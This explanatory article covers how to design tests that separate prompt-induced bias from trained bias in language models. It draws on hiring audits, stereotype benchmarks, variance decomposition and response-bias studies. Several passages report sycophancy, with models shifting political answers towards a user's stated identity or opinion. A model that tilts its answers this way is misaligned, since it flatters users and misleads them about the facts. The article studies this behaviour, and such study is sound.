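# Telling context-induced bias from trained bias in language models

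## What separates a passing bias from a lasting one

A language model's answers can systematically favor one group, party or option. A passing bias comes from the text in front of the model, such as a role to play or a remark by the user, and disappears when that text is removed. A lasting bias comes from training and appears across many tasks. Deleting a sentence from the prompt can remove a bias which that sentence caused, but it does little against one that comes from training.

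A hiring experiment shows how hard it can be to tell a passing bias from a lasting one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés and asked whether each candidate should get an interview. Copies of a résumé differed only in details, such as the name, that suggested the candidate's race and gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, invited Black and white candidates at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. With the same instructions, the model now favoured Black candidates by 11 percentage points.

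The bias seems more likely to be a tendency left by training, which a longer, more realistic prompt brings out, than a product of the company text. The gap was small without that text, but every gap that opened favored Black and female candidates, in all of the models and with text from Meta, General Motors or Palantir. When Karvonen and Marks cut every phrase about diversity from Meta's text and reran three commercial models, the gap stayed about as large. The experiment did not, however, trace the bias back to training.

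### Weights and context

A language model's answer depends on its *weights* and its *context*. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Training sets them, and they stay the same between conversations until the developer changes the model. The context is all the text the model has when it answers, including the question, the conversation so far, any documents, and any stored notes about the user. It often begins with a *system prompt*, which contains instructions that the company running the service writes and that users usually do not see.

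Training has two broad stages, and a bias can enter at either. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result, a *base model*, continues a passage fluently but does not reliably behave as an assistant. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, typically by training it on example answers and then rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

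A language model gives each possible answer *y* a probability P(*y* | *c*, θ), where *c* is the context and θ the weights, and the software picks an answer from those probabilities. Every answer depends on both, since even a bare question is a context, and the same text can produce a different answer from a different model. A single reply therefore can't be attributed to the prompt or the weights alone. Researchers can test whether a bias persists when they change the context but keep the weights, and whether it persists when they give the same context to another model. Processing a prompt doesn't change θ, so an effect that depends on the prompt ends when the prompt is removed.

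### Bias against a comparison

Bias here means a systematic difference in a model's answers that the facts of the task do not justify, measured against a stated comparison. In the hiring experiment, the comparison was the same résumé under another name, so qualifications could not explain the gap. Political questions have no such matched case. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) uses two standards instead. One is a neutral band, fixed in advance, from 4 to 6 on a 0–10 scale for abortion and Catalan independence. The other is the answer the model gives to a user who has revealed nothing about themselves. The two standards can give different results. For example, a model whose answer moves from 4.5 to 5.5 according to the user's politics stays within the neutral band but still treats users differently.

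Some researchers use "bias" more loosely. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the strong repetition of one answer where many would do, as when a model that should pick a random butterfly keeps picking the Monarch. This kind of bias is not unjust to anyone, but measuring it poses the same problem.

B(*c*) is the bias measured in context *c*, for instance the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates. The cases below differ in how B(*c*) behaves as *c* changes, and why it behaves that way.

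### Four cases

The simplest case is a *dispositional bias*, one that training has fixed in the weights and that appears across a wide range of contexts. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a test of social stereotypes in Bangla and English, comes close to an example. When the text left the answer open, GPT-4.1-mini leaned towards the stereotype under all three wordings tested. The wording changed the size of the bias a great deal, with scores ranging from 0.264 to 0.475 in English and from 0.141 to 0.402 in Bangla. When the text named the non-stereotyped person as the answer, accuracy was at least 0.979 for every model in both languages, except for one small model in Bangla. So even a bias that holds under every wording may appear only when the text leaves the answer open.

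Vo and colleagues tested far more than three wordings. They asked a model each question 30 times directly and then once in each of 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for the front of a birthday invitation. One Olmo 3 model chose the monarch in 100% of direct runs and 93% of the scenarios. When asked for a random number, the same model gave 42 in 73% of direct runs but only 13% of the scenarios. Across 4,442 questions and four models, about a quarter of the strongly repeated answers persisted in the scenarios. An answer that a model repeats many times under one phrasing is therefore weak evidence of a disposition.

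A *conditional disposition* is a lasting tendency from training that appears only in a certain kind of context. B(*c*) is near zero for most prompts and clearly above or below zero for the rest. The hiring result is probably an example, and researchers can also deliberately plant such tendencies with a trigger phrase.

In a plain *context-induced bias*, the context itself supplies the slant. A model told to play a bigot in a novel will write bigoted lines, and it will stop when the role is removed. A *removal test*, which reruns the same questions without the suspected text, can't distinguish this case from the hiring prompts, because the bias disappears in both. The source of the bias's direction is a better clue. A role instruction states the direction, and an instruction to play the bigot's opponent would reverse it. The company descriptions stated no preference for either race, and swapping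 one company for another did not change the direction.

There is no sharp boundary between passing and lasting bias. A model can play a bigot only because pretraining taught it what bigots write. Agreement with the user is even harder to classify. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), adding one line in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican moved GPT-5's average score on a political test from about −1.07, left of centre, to +0.47, right of it. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint. The added line set the direction of the change, but the tendency to shift towards the asker's views, which researchers call sycophancy, is part of the model.

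The same experiment leads to the remaining case, an *artefact of the test*, where the score reflects the test's design. A line presenting the asker as progressive barely changed the models' answers, and one presenting the asker as a neutral academic auditor changed them little. These results fit two explanations. One, given in the paper's title, is that the models answer a bare political questionnaire as if a left-leaning researcher had sent it, so part of the "lean" that auditors report is a response to the audit. The other is that the models do lean left by default, so they have little to adjust for a progressive asker.

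Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found a less ambiguous artefact. They tested eight models for nine errors of judgement known from psychology, such as underestimating how long a plan will take. Each model made its decisions with no earlier message from the user, after a neutral message, and after a message containing biased reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias, on a scale with a maximum of 1, was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after the neutral one and 0.401 after the biased one. Adding a neutral message therefore raised the score by 0.086, and replacing it with a biased one lowered the score by 0.035. Without the neutral condition, the biased reasoning would have appeared to make the model more biased. A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models and lowered it in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

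### Three time scales

Whether a bias is passing or lasting also depends on the time span considered, and the shortest span that matters is one conversation. A user who states an opinion can strongly bias the answers within that conversation. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the share of answers that treated one side as clear-cut rose from 18% to 38% when the user stated an opinion, and the share that left out the other side's facts rose from 9% to 28%. A new conversation without the stated opinion returns to the lower rates.

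*Standing context* lasts longer because it stays in place across conversations. Examples include a system prompt or a profile that the service keeps about a user. Suppose an employer pasted its culture page into the system prompt of a screening tool and got the gap that Karvonen and Marks measured. The gap would persist from week to week and affect every applicant. To anyone outside the company, it would look like a property of the model, even though the employer could remove it by editing the prompt.

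At the longest, a trained bias lasts for the life of a model version, until the developer replaces the weights. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, with 24,024 paired job postings for each, and reports that the direction of racial bias reversed from older models to newer ones. An audit of one version is therefore poor evidence about the next, even when the product keeps its name.

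The four cases don't correspond to different time scales. A role in a system prompt can slant answers for months even if the model has no underlying disposition to slant them. A conditional disposition may stay in the weights for a version's whole life but appear in only a handful of conversations.

### States and traits in people

Psychologists had this problem first. A questionnaire that finds someone anxious on a Tuesday may have found an anxious person or a bad Tuesday. Latent state-trait theory, which the psychologist Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed from the early 1990s, starts from the premise that nobody measures a trait in a "situational vacuum", in the phrase of *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*. It splits a score Y, for a given question at a given time, into a sum:

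Y = ξ + ζ + ε

*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait, ξ, as a person's expected score averaged over situations. The latent state is the person's expected score in a particular situation, and the state residual, ζ, is the difference between the latent state and the trait. The rest of the observed score is measurement error, ε. For a language model, ξ becomes the average answer over contexts, ζ the shift that a particular context produces, and ε mostly the randomness in how the software picks among probable words.

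The translation exposes two difficulties. First, an average over contexts depends on which contexts are included. Mistral Small's racial gap in the hiring test averages about 2 points over bare prompts and about 11 over prompts with Meta's text, and neither figure is the model's "true" trait. Second, *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* explains that when researchers do not control or record the situations, the state residual ζ mixes a situation's effect on everybody with its effect on one person in particular. A conditional disposition is an effect of the second kind, since one model may have it and another may not. A simple split into stable and variable parts therefore puts it in the variable part, mixed with the effects that situations have on all models.

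*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of human behaviour is a passing state and how much is a stable trait. The study used 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, with each user's three posts taken from different communities. It scored every post on 26 scales of personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk, and found that 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person and 26% was between people. These figures describe people's writing, so they can't be used as an estimate of how much of a language model's bias comes from its prompt.

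The split is uncertain even for people. The 74% includes measurement error along with real responses to the situation. Harry and colleagues argue that noise is not the main explanation, because two scoring methods gave similar shares and because the posts differed in expected ways, with more signs of distress in a community about suicide. But on any single scale the two methods' scores hardly correlated (0.06 on average), which suggests a lot of noise. The 26% is also too high, because with only three posts each, people's averages would differ by chance even if the people were the same. Harry and colleagues call it a likely upper bound. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) corrected for this on the five main personality traits in the same data, and the share between people fell to about 1%.

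### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

Telling a trait from a state, in a person or a model, requires repeated measurement across situations. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which applies trait theory to language models, draws on the psychologist Gordon Allport's idea that one tendency can produce different acts. An agreeable person, for example, might reassure a friend in one setting and accept a compromise in another. A model's slant may likewise appear in its score on one task and in its tone or choice of facts on another.

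Human moods are a poor guide to how long a model's bias lasts. A person's bad mood can carry over from morning to afternoon, but it fades. An upsetting passage stays in a model's context word for word until the conversation ends or the software trims it, and each new conversation starts fresh except for any standing context. A model's weights stay fixed until a new version changes them all at once, whereas people change slowly.

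The biggest difference between measuring bias in language models and in people is that a model can be copied. A researcher can give identical copies the same prompt with one sentence changed, and repeat the comparison thousands of times. A psychologist can never see how the same person, at the same moment, would have answered without the upsetting news. Repeating an unchanged prompt also shows how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from sampling, which researchers studying people have to infer from a statistical model. A run can even repeat exactly if the weights, software, settings and random numbers are the same, though users of commercial services seldom control all of these.

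## Designing a test that tells the two apart

A test separates context-induced bias from trained bias by measuring how the bias, B(*c*), changes when the model is asked the same questions in many contexts. Each of the eight steps below guards against a specific mistake.

### Fix the measure, then list the contexts

The first step is to decide what counts as bias before collecting any answers. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models for the same stereotypes in two formats. The model either judged a single case, such as whether a school should hire Mary, or had to choose between two, such as Mary and James. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. On RedditBias, a set of paired sentences, the models' gender scores were between 0.51 and 0.82 when they had to choose, and between −0.16 and 0.16 when they judged one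 sentence at a time. A tester who used yes/no questions for the bare prompt and a forced choice for the realistic one could therefore mistake the effect of changing the format for an effect of context.

The tester also has to decide which part of a reply to score for bias. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models for both a forced choice and a written reason. In 34% of 7,959 replies, only one of the two counted as biased. In most of these mismatches, the choice matched the stereotype but the reason did not endorse it.

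The test also needs a rule for scoring refusals, and counting them as fair answers is risky. When Marcuzzi and colleagues added a "prefer not to answer" option, one Qwen3 model chose it in 44% of the RedditBias comparisons. The gender score for its remaining answers was 0.71, compared with 0.68 without the option.

The second step is to list the contexts the model will meet in use and roughly how common each one is. Without the list, the score may reflect prompts that nobody sends. Gan and colleagues measured how much error comes from testing too few contexts. They gave the models 200 stereotype statements under 18 conditions, which varied the task, the assigned role, the viewpoint and the emotional tone, and used the average over all 18 as the reference. They then simulated small audits of 200 answers per model. When all the answers came from one condition, the audit missed the reference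 by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the 200 answers over four conditions cut the error to 6.3 points, over nine to 3.8, and over all 18 to about 1.9.

That reference is an equally weighted average over conditions the researchers chose. Covering more of those conditions brings an audit closer to that average, but can't make up for leaving out prompts that matter, such as the realistic hiring prompts Karvonen and Marks used.

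### Build matched pairs and run them everywhere

The third step is to build pairs of items that differ only in the attribute under test, like one résumé under two names. If the résumés differ in anything else, a difference in qualifications can pass for bias. Matching also makes the test more precise. If *A* and *B* are the scores of the two versions, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

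A strong résumé tends to win an interview under either name and a weak one under neither, so the two scores have a large covariance. Subtracting one score from the other therefore removes much of the variation between résumés.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and repeated sampling can help when two models answer the same questions, a case where the algebra is identical. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance if the analysis ignores the pairing. Pairing reduces the required difference to about 8 points, and collecting many answers to each question as well reduces it to 2 to 4.

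Someone also has to read the pairs. When Gan and colleagues rewrote their statements in the formats of other bias tests, a manual review of 200 rewritten items found critical faults in 17.

The fourth step is to run every item in every context. If the teaching jobs appear only with school prompts and the nursing jobs only with hospital prompts, nobody can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the job. Giving every model the same combinations also shows whether a context affects some models more than others. In the same study, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once when the same 200 statements appeared in four test formats.

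Crossing every item with every context takes 80,000 answers per model for a hundred pairs of items, 40 contexts and ten repeats. An alternative that needs fewer answers is to cross everything in a small pilot and then draw combinations of item and context at random. In the 200-answer audits, random draws from the whole set did almost exactly as well as deliberate coverage of all 18 conditions.

### Add a bare prompt, filler and both answer orders

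The fifth step adds two comparison contexts. The first is the bare prompt, which contains only the question and is the baseline for measuring any change. The second is neutral filler, which is irrelevant text of the same length and form as the context under test. Without the filler, the effect of adding any text at all can be mistaken for the effect of what the text says. A neutral message exposed this kind of artefact in the experiment by Weerasekara and colleagues.

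Adding meaningless characters to a prompt can change how well a model answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) padded multiple-choice questions with spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. Averaged over six benchmarks, the most harmful padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by only 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. A bias score might change less than accuracy, but a paragraph about a company changes a prompt's length and layout as well as its content, so the filler should also be a paragraph in the same position.

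The sixth step is to control for answer order. Some models have a response bias, a habit of favouring one answer position whatever the question. If James is always option A, a habit of answering "A" looks like a preference for men. Random ordering cancels the habit on average, and asking each question in both orders cancels it within every pair. Marcuzzi and colleagues used both orders, which also lets a tester distinguish a model that prefers James, and picks him both times, from one that prefers "A" and switches names. They applied this check to replies in which a model said it was choosing at random. On a test that asked who was more likely to have made a toxic remark, one Qwen3 model picked the same gender in both orders every time. However, their "prefer not to answer" option always came last, so a position habit could have affected how often models chose it.

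### Repeat in fresh sessions, then remove the context

The seventh step is to ask each question several times, each time in a new session. Within one session, earlier answers become part of the context, and a model may repeat or offset its previous choice. Without repeats, random variation can't be distinguished from an effect of context. Gan and colleagues compared the effect of wording with random variation on 320 combinations of model and statement. Answers changed in 10.5% of cases on average across three wordings of a question, and in 6.3% across three identical calls. A study without identical calls would have attributed the whole 10.5% to wording.

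Those calls used temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable next word, so even this setting doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that scores on reasoning tasks varied about as much between runs at temperature zero as at 0.7. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a test of Filipino stereotypes, reports an extreme case in which two runs of SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat gave outlying bias scores of −1.00 on one prompt about the interests of gay people. A tester who had run the model only once might have reported that figure.

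It is less clear how many times to repeat each question. Wang splits the variance of a score into variance from the choice of questions and variance from the randomness of each answer. Averaging over repeats reduces only the variance from randomness, but that is typically the larger part in paired comparisons between models, so repeats help a lot. Messing (2026) seems to find the opposite in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that spent the same money on more questions and then on more wordings.

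The two results are consistent because a new question averages over both the variation between questions and the noise between runs, while a repeat averages over only the noise. A tester should therefore run enough repeats to estimate the noise, then add more questions and contexts, and return to repeats once good questions run out.

The eighth step is to run the removal test twice, once with filler in place of the suspected text and once with nothing in its place. Suppose the gap is 10 points with a company description. If it falls to about 1 point in both runs, the content of the description matters. If it is 9 points with filler and 1 with nothing, the extra text matters but its content hardly does. If it stays near 10 in both runs, the description isn't the cause, and the remaining possibilities are a disposition and a flaw in the measure. A gap that disappears can still come from a conditional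 disposition, as the hiring prompts showed.

The tester has to remove all the added context. A new chat can still include notes the account has stored about the user, and someone testing a commercial product may be unable to remove its system prompt. The tester should also decide beforehand how small a gap counts as gone, since a small test can miss a gap that is still there. Without the removal test, a developer might retrain a model to fix a bias caused by one line in its system prompt.

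### Splitting the score into parts

The results of such a test fit a simple sum. If *Y* is the measured bias of model *m* in context *c*, on item pair *i* and repeat *r*, then

*Y* = μ + M*ₘ* + C*₍c₎* + (MC)*ₘ₍c₎* + I*ᵢ* + ε

The first term, μ, is the mean bias across all models, contexts and items. It includes any lasting bias that all the models share and any fault in the items that shifts every score in the same direction.

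M*ₘ* is the model effect, the difference between one model's average and the overall mean. The sum μ + M*ₘ* is that model's average bias over the tested contexts, which is where a dispositional bias should appear. M*ₘ* alone can mislead, because ten models with an identical lasting bias would all have a model effect of zero.

C*₍c₎* is the context effect, the amount by which a context moves all the models together. An instruction to play a bigot would probably have a large context effect. The interaction, (MC)*ₘ₍c₎*, measures how differently a context moves one model from the others, whether it moves that model more or in the opposite direction. A conditional disposition that only one model has would appear in the interaction.

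The term I*ᵢ* is the effect of the item, since some jobs or topics produce more bias than others. A fuller formula would let items interact with models and contexts. The last term, ε, is noise, mostly random variation between repeats.

The formula sorts differences by where they appear, which does not always indicate their cause. The hiring gaps ran in the same direction in every model, so the formula would count much of their size as a context effect, even though they probably came from training. A large C*₍c₎* can therefore reflect a conditional disposition that every model in the panel shares.

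### Two models with the same average

An invented example shows why the average is not enough. Two models take the same test in four contexts, starting with the bare prompt. The figures are gaps in percentage points.

| | Bare prompt | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Mean | Sample variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 40.7 |

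Model A has much the same bias in all four contexts, as a dispositional bias would produce. Model B has almost none in two contexts and about twice model A's in the other two. A test that uses only the bare prompt gives model A a score of 6 and model B a score of 0, so model B looks fair. A test that reports only the mean across contexts gives both models a 6, so they look alike.

The sample variance measures this difference. It is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the number of contexts. The variance is 2/3 for model A and 122/3 for model B. The standard error of the mean, √(variance ÷ number of contexts), is about 0.4 points for model A and 3.2 for model B. The tester needs about 41 contexts to bring model B's standard error down to 1 point, because 40.7 ÷ *n* = 1 when *n* is 40.7. Model A's standard error is already below 1 point with four contexts.

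In the formula, both model effects are zero. The context effects are −3, −2, +2 and +3. The interactions are +3, +3, −3 and −3 for model A, with the signs reversed for model B. Model A hardly changes across contexts, but the calculation assigns each context an effect shared by both models, then uses the interaction to cancel most of it for model A. We can infer little about contexts in general from a split based on only two models, and a larger panel would be more informative.

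The standard error also assumes that the four contexts are a random sample of many. If they are the only four in which anyone will use the model, the mean is 6, aside from sampling noise, and testing 41 contexts would be unnecessary. A more precise mean would also be of little use for model B, because no context's result is close to it. The better next step is to find out what contexts 3 and 4 have in common and apply the removal test to that feature.

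More items would not help model B much either. Messing gives a formula for planning such tests. Simplified to one model, and with contexts in place of prompt wordings, it reads

Var(mean) = σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(context)/*K* + σ²(item × context)/*NK* + σ²(noise)/*NKR*

for *N* items, *K* contexts and *R* repeats. The second term shrinks only when *K* grows. A tester who keeps adding items in one context gets a narrower error bar around a figure that may be far from the average over contexts. Messing simulated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies. The simulation used one prompt wording and one judge, meaning a language model that grades the replies. At 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all wordings and judges only 78% of the time, and with fewer comparisons they did better.

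### Contextual StereoSet

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) carried out much of this procedure on a large scale in *Contextual StereoSet*. They started from StereoSet, an older test in which a model picks one of three ways to complete a text: a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated. They kept the three options fixed and added an opening line to set the scene. The line combined one of 12 countries, one of five years from 1990 to 2030, one of three styles (gossip, conversation or direct statement) and one of two observers (someone like "you" or someone unlike "you"), which gives 360 contexts in total.

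Six models answered 50 items in all 360 contexts at three temperatures, for 54,000 answers each. Eight models answered 4,229 items in 72 contexts and two baselines, for about 313,000 answers each. The paper reports a total of 13 models, but its lists for the two tests include only 12 different ones.

The main results are paired contrasts. For each item, Basu and Chakraborty take the share of answers that chose the stereotype under one setting, subtract the share under another, and average over items:

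Δ = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*ᵢ,₁₉₉₀ − *S*ᵢ,₂₀₃₀)

Both shares come from the same item, and the prompts differ in only one number, so neither the item's content nor the prompt's length can explain the difference between the shares.

All eight models on the smaller grid chose stereotypes more often for 1990 than for 2030, by 1.5 to 8 percentage points. All six models on the full grid did too, and the difference was statistically significant in four. In the formula above, this difference is mainly a context effect.

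The effects of style and observer look more like interactions. Gossip significantly raised the stereotype rate by 3 to 7 points in five of the six models on the full grid, but lowered it in Llama and Mistral models on one of the smaller grid's two tasks. An observer unlike "you" raised the rate by 13.3 points in DeepSeek v3.2 and 11.7 in Grok 4.1, but only 0.1 in Claude Haiku 4.5.

Grok's observer effect on the full grid may have depended on the 50 items used or on the particular mix of contexts. In those items, the model fills a gap in a sentence. On the smaller grid, with over 1,800 items of the same kind, the effect was −0.7 points and not significant. It was +6.5 points when the model chose a following sentence instead.

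Basu and Chakraborty propose replacing a single score with a *Context Sensitivity Fingerprint*. It consists of the overall stereotype rate, the spread of that rate along each of the four dimensions, and the paired contrasts with confidence intervals and a correction for multiple comparisons. The spread for location, for example, is the standard deviation across countries for each item, averaged over items. On the full grid, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest stereotype rate, 80%, and a spread of only 0.03 between observers. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest rate, 70%, and a spread of 0.13. A single score would rank DeepSeek as the less biased model and hide how much its answers depend on the audience. Because the spread can't fall below zero, chance variation tends to inflate it. The paired contrasts are a safer guide because they can take either sign.

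The more serious problem is the wording of the question, which has the model choose the option "most people would consider typical". If a stereotype was more widespread in 1990, the model's answer may accurately reflect that, in which case the test has measured knowledge of stereotypes. Basu and Chakraborty accept this reading and reply that any application relying on such judgements will inherit the shift. Their point is fair for a tool that predicts public attitudes, but it is weak evidence that a model would treat anyone worse.

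Their small experiments with decisions don't settle the matter. In one, a bank could approve one of three loans. Claude Haiku chose the Mueller family every time when the setting was California in 1970, and the Patel family every time when it was Dearborn, Michigan, in 2024. But the prompt asked what most loan officers would do, and the applications were not matched. The Patels wanted to expand a shop they had run for eight years, while the Muellers wanted to open a brewery. The answers clearly changed with the context, but the change could have been a response to the businesses as much as to the families.

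The baselines show why filler matters. For Llama 3.1 8B on the task of choosing a following sentence, the average rate across the contexts was 6.3 points below the rate for the original StereoSet prompt and 16.6 points below the rate for a prompt that set the scene without a place or year. Setting the scene alone therefore raised the rate by about 10 points. No filler matched the words giving the place and year, so the drop when they appear could come from their meaning or from the additional text. The contrast between 1990 and 2030 avoids this problem.

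### How much comes from the prompt

Several research groups have estimated how much of a score's variance comes from the model, the prompt and resampling. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula above without its item term. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 repeats of each. For originality, the model explained 41% of the variance, the prompt 36%, their interaction 12% and resampling 11%. For the number of ideas, the model explained 51%, the prompt 4% and resampling 34%.

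Both sets of figures come from the same answers, so they differ because the researchers scored different things. Some of the prompts encouraged originality, for instance by assigning a creative persona or warning against generic ideas, but none was meant to change the number. A prompt's share of the variance depends on how strongly the chosen prompts affect what is being measured. In a bias test, that share would probably be small if the prompts were ten polite rewordings and large if they came from ten users with different politics.

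Romanou and colleagues measured how much of the variance in whether each model answered correctly came from prompt changes that kept the meaning, such as typos, padding and paraphrases. These changes accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and over a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt was run only once, so these shares include resampling noise and are upper limits. The prompt changes accounted for over half the variance on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while on four other benchmarks question difficulty was the main source of variance. The researchers' explanation is that many models now know the MMLU and GPQA material about equally well, which leaves formatting as a main source of difference.

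Messing also used MMLU and found that the prompt accounted for only 2.7% of the variance and the questions for about 80%. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, where a typo that spoils one question counts in full. Messing split the variance of the average score, where such accidents largely cancel over 200 questions. The prompts differed too. Messing used four ordinary wordings, while Romanou and colleagues used typos and stray punctuation. A fifth wording in Messing's study left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%.

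When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader can affect the score more than the wording of the prompt. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributes 44% of the variance of the average score to differences among three judge models and under 0.5% to prompt wording. Most answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed about the few borderline ones. A bias audit that uses a model to grade free text could have the same problem. In that case, adding a second judge would help more than adding another hundred questions.

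In other tasks, no single factor explains much. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons and compared the ratings with how much the pupils went on to learn. The model explained about 7% of the variance in the errors and the prompt about 2%, although the uncertainty range for the prompt was 0 to 58%. Combinations of factors explained more. For example, the combination of model, rating question and transcript explained 19%. A long transcript contains many details that can affect a model's rating, whereas a short factual question contains few.

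The effect of resampling can also look small because of how a study measures it. Potatmitis and colleagues ran each setup 30 times on six reasoning and writing tasks and attributed only about 1% of the variance to repeats. That figure covers shifts that raise or lower a whole run's results. Randomness in individual answers would be part of the quarter of the variance that their analysis left unexplained.

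These percentages don't come from bias scores and shouldn't be applied to them. Matched pairs remove much of the variation in question difficulty that dominates Messing's MMLU result, so the shares from other sources of variation would rise. Messing recommends running a small pilot that crosses all the factors, then calculating which addition would reduce the error most. In the invented example, a pilot would show that adding contexts helps most for model B, while adding items or repeats helps most for model A.

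## Checking that a stable score reflects a disposition

A stable score may still not measure what the test was designed to measure. Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point agreement scale whatever the statement is, and keeps doing so across weeks, sessions and system prompts. Because of this response bias towards high numbers, the model will consistently score as rather anxious on a questionnaire full of statements like "I worry about things" and as rather calm on one full of statements like "I keep my cool".

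Tests of prejudice have the same weakness. If every statement on a scale is sexist, a model that tends to agree regardless of content looks sexist, and one that tends to disagree looks fair.

### Forward- and reverse-worded items

Psychologists deal with this by mixing items that point in opposite directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express the idea as a formula for a single answer, *x*:

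*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5). The trait, θ, is where the model would fall on the scale if it responded only to content. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-worded item, where agreeing indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-worded item, where agreeing indicates less. The response bias, *b*, is positive if the model tends to choose high numbers and negative if it tends to choose low ones. The last term, ε, is the noise in a single answer.

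Two invented models, without noise, show how a pair of items separates θ from *b* on a test of anxiety.

| | θ | *b* | "I worry about things" (*k* = +1) | "I keep my cool" (*k* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model Q | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Both models score 4 on the first item alone. The second item distinguishes them because the trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the response bias moves them in the same direction. Adding half the difference between the answers to the midpoint recovers the trait, which is 3 + (4 − 2)/2 = 4 for model P and 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 for model Q. Subtracting the midpoint from the average of the two answers recovers the bias, which is 0 for P and 1 for Q.

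Matched pairs largely avoid the problem because subtracting one rating from the other cancels *b*, unless the ratings reach the top of the scale. An opinion questionnaire usually has no second version to subtract. For choices between two options, swapping the options serves the same purpose as reverse wording.

### Personality tests on 56 models

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks. Five came from a 300-item personality questionnaire, and 24 measured attitudes to risk, some through choices between gambles. They compared the models' answers with existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality questionnaire and 1,507 for the risk tests.

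For each of the five personality traits, the researchers correlated the average answer to forward-worded items with the average answer to reverse-worded items. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on one set score low on the other, and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, the correlation is positive. The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

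When trait and bias are independent and noise is small, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents, where ρ is the correlation. This share is 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. The five models that gave the same number for every item don't explain the result. Without them, the correlations were +0.55 to +0.74, and the share was still about 78–87%.

The study also undermines a standard sign of a good questionnaire, that its items correlate with one another. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the average correlation between items in the models' answers fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-worded items rose (*r* = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). It averaged 0.61 where nearly all the items were worded in the same direction and was close to zero where half were reverse-worded. Response bias would produce this pattern because it pushes all the raw answers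 the same way, which makes items worded in the same direction seem to agree. Once the tester flips the reverse-worded answers for scoring, the bias pushes them away from the answers to the other items.

More capable models show less response bias. Among the 46 open models (1 to 70 billion weights), bias fell slightly with size, but not significantly for any trait. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48). The average for people was 0.09, but averaging cancels out opposite biases in different individuals. The commercial models had about as much bias as a typical individual on two of the five traits and roughly twice as much on two others.

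These shares describe differences between models. A trait that all the models had to the same degree would add nothing to the shares, so the study can't rule out dispositions that the models have in common. On the personality questionnaire, however, the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint, so there is little sign of a strong common trait in this panel.

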